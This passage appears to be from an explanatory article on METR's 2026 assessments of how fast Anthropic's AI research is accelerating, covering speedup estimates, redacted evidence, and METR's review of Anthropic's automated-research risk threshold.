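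METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

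Access to staff was less useful here than access to data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

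Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. The argument is serious because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

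METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR reached this view from the private version of the risk report and other internal data, without having to explain how any model works.

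Anthropic did not block this conclusion, but the arrangement does not require the company to accept it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures. Until a law or contract requires otherwise, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and how to respond.
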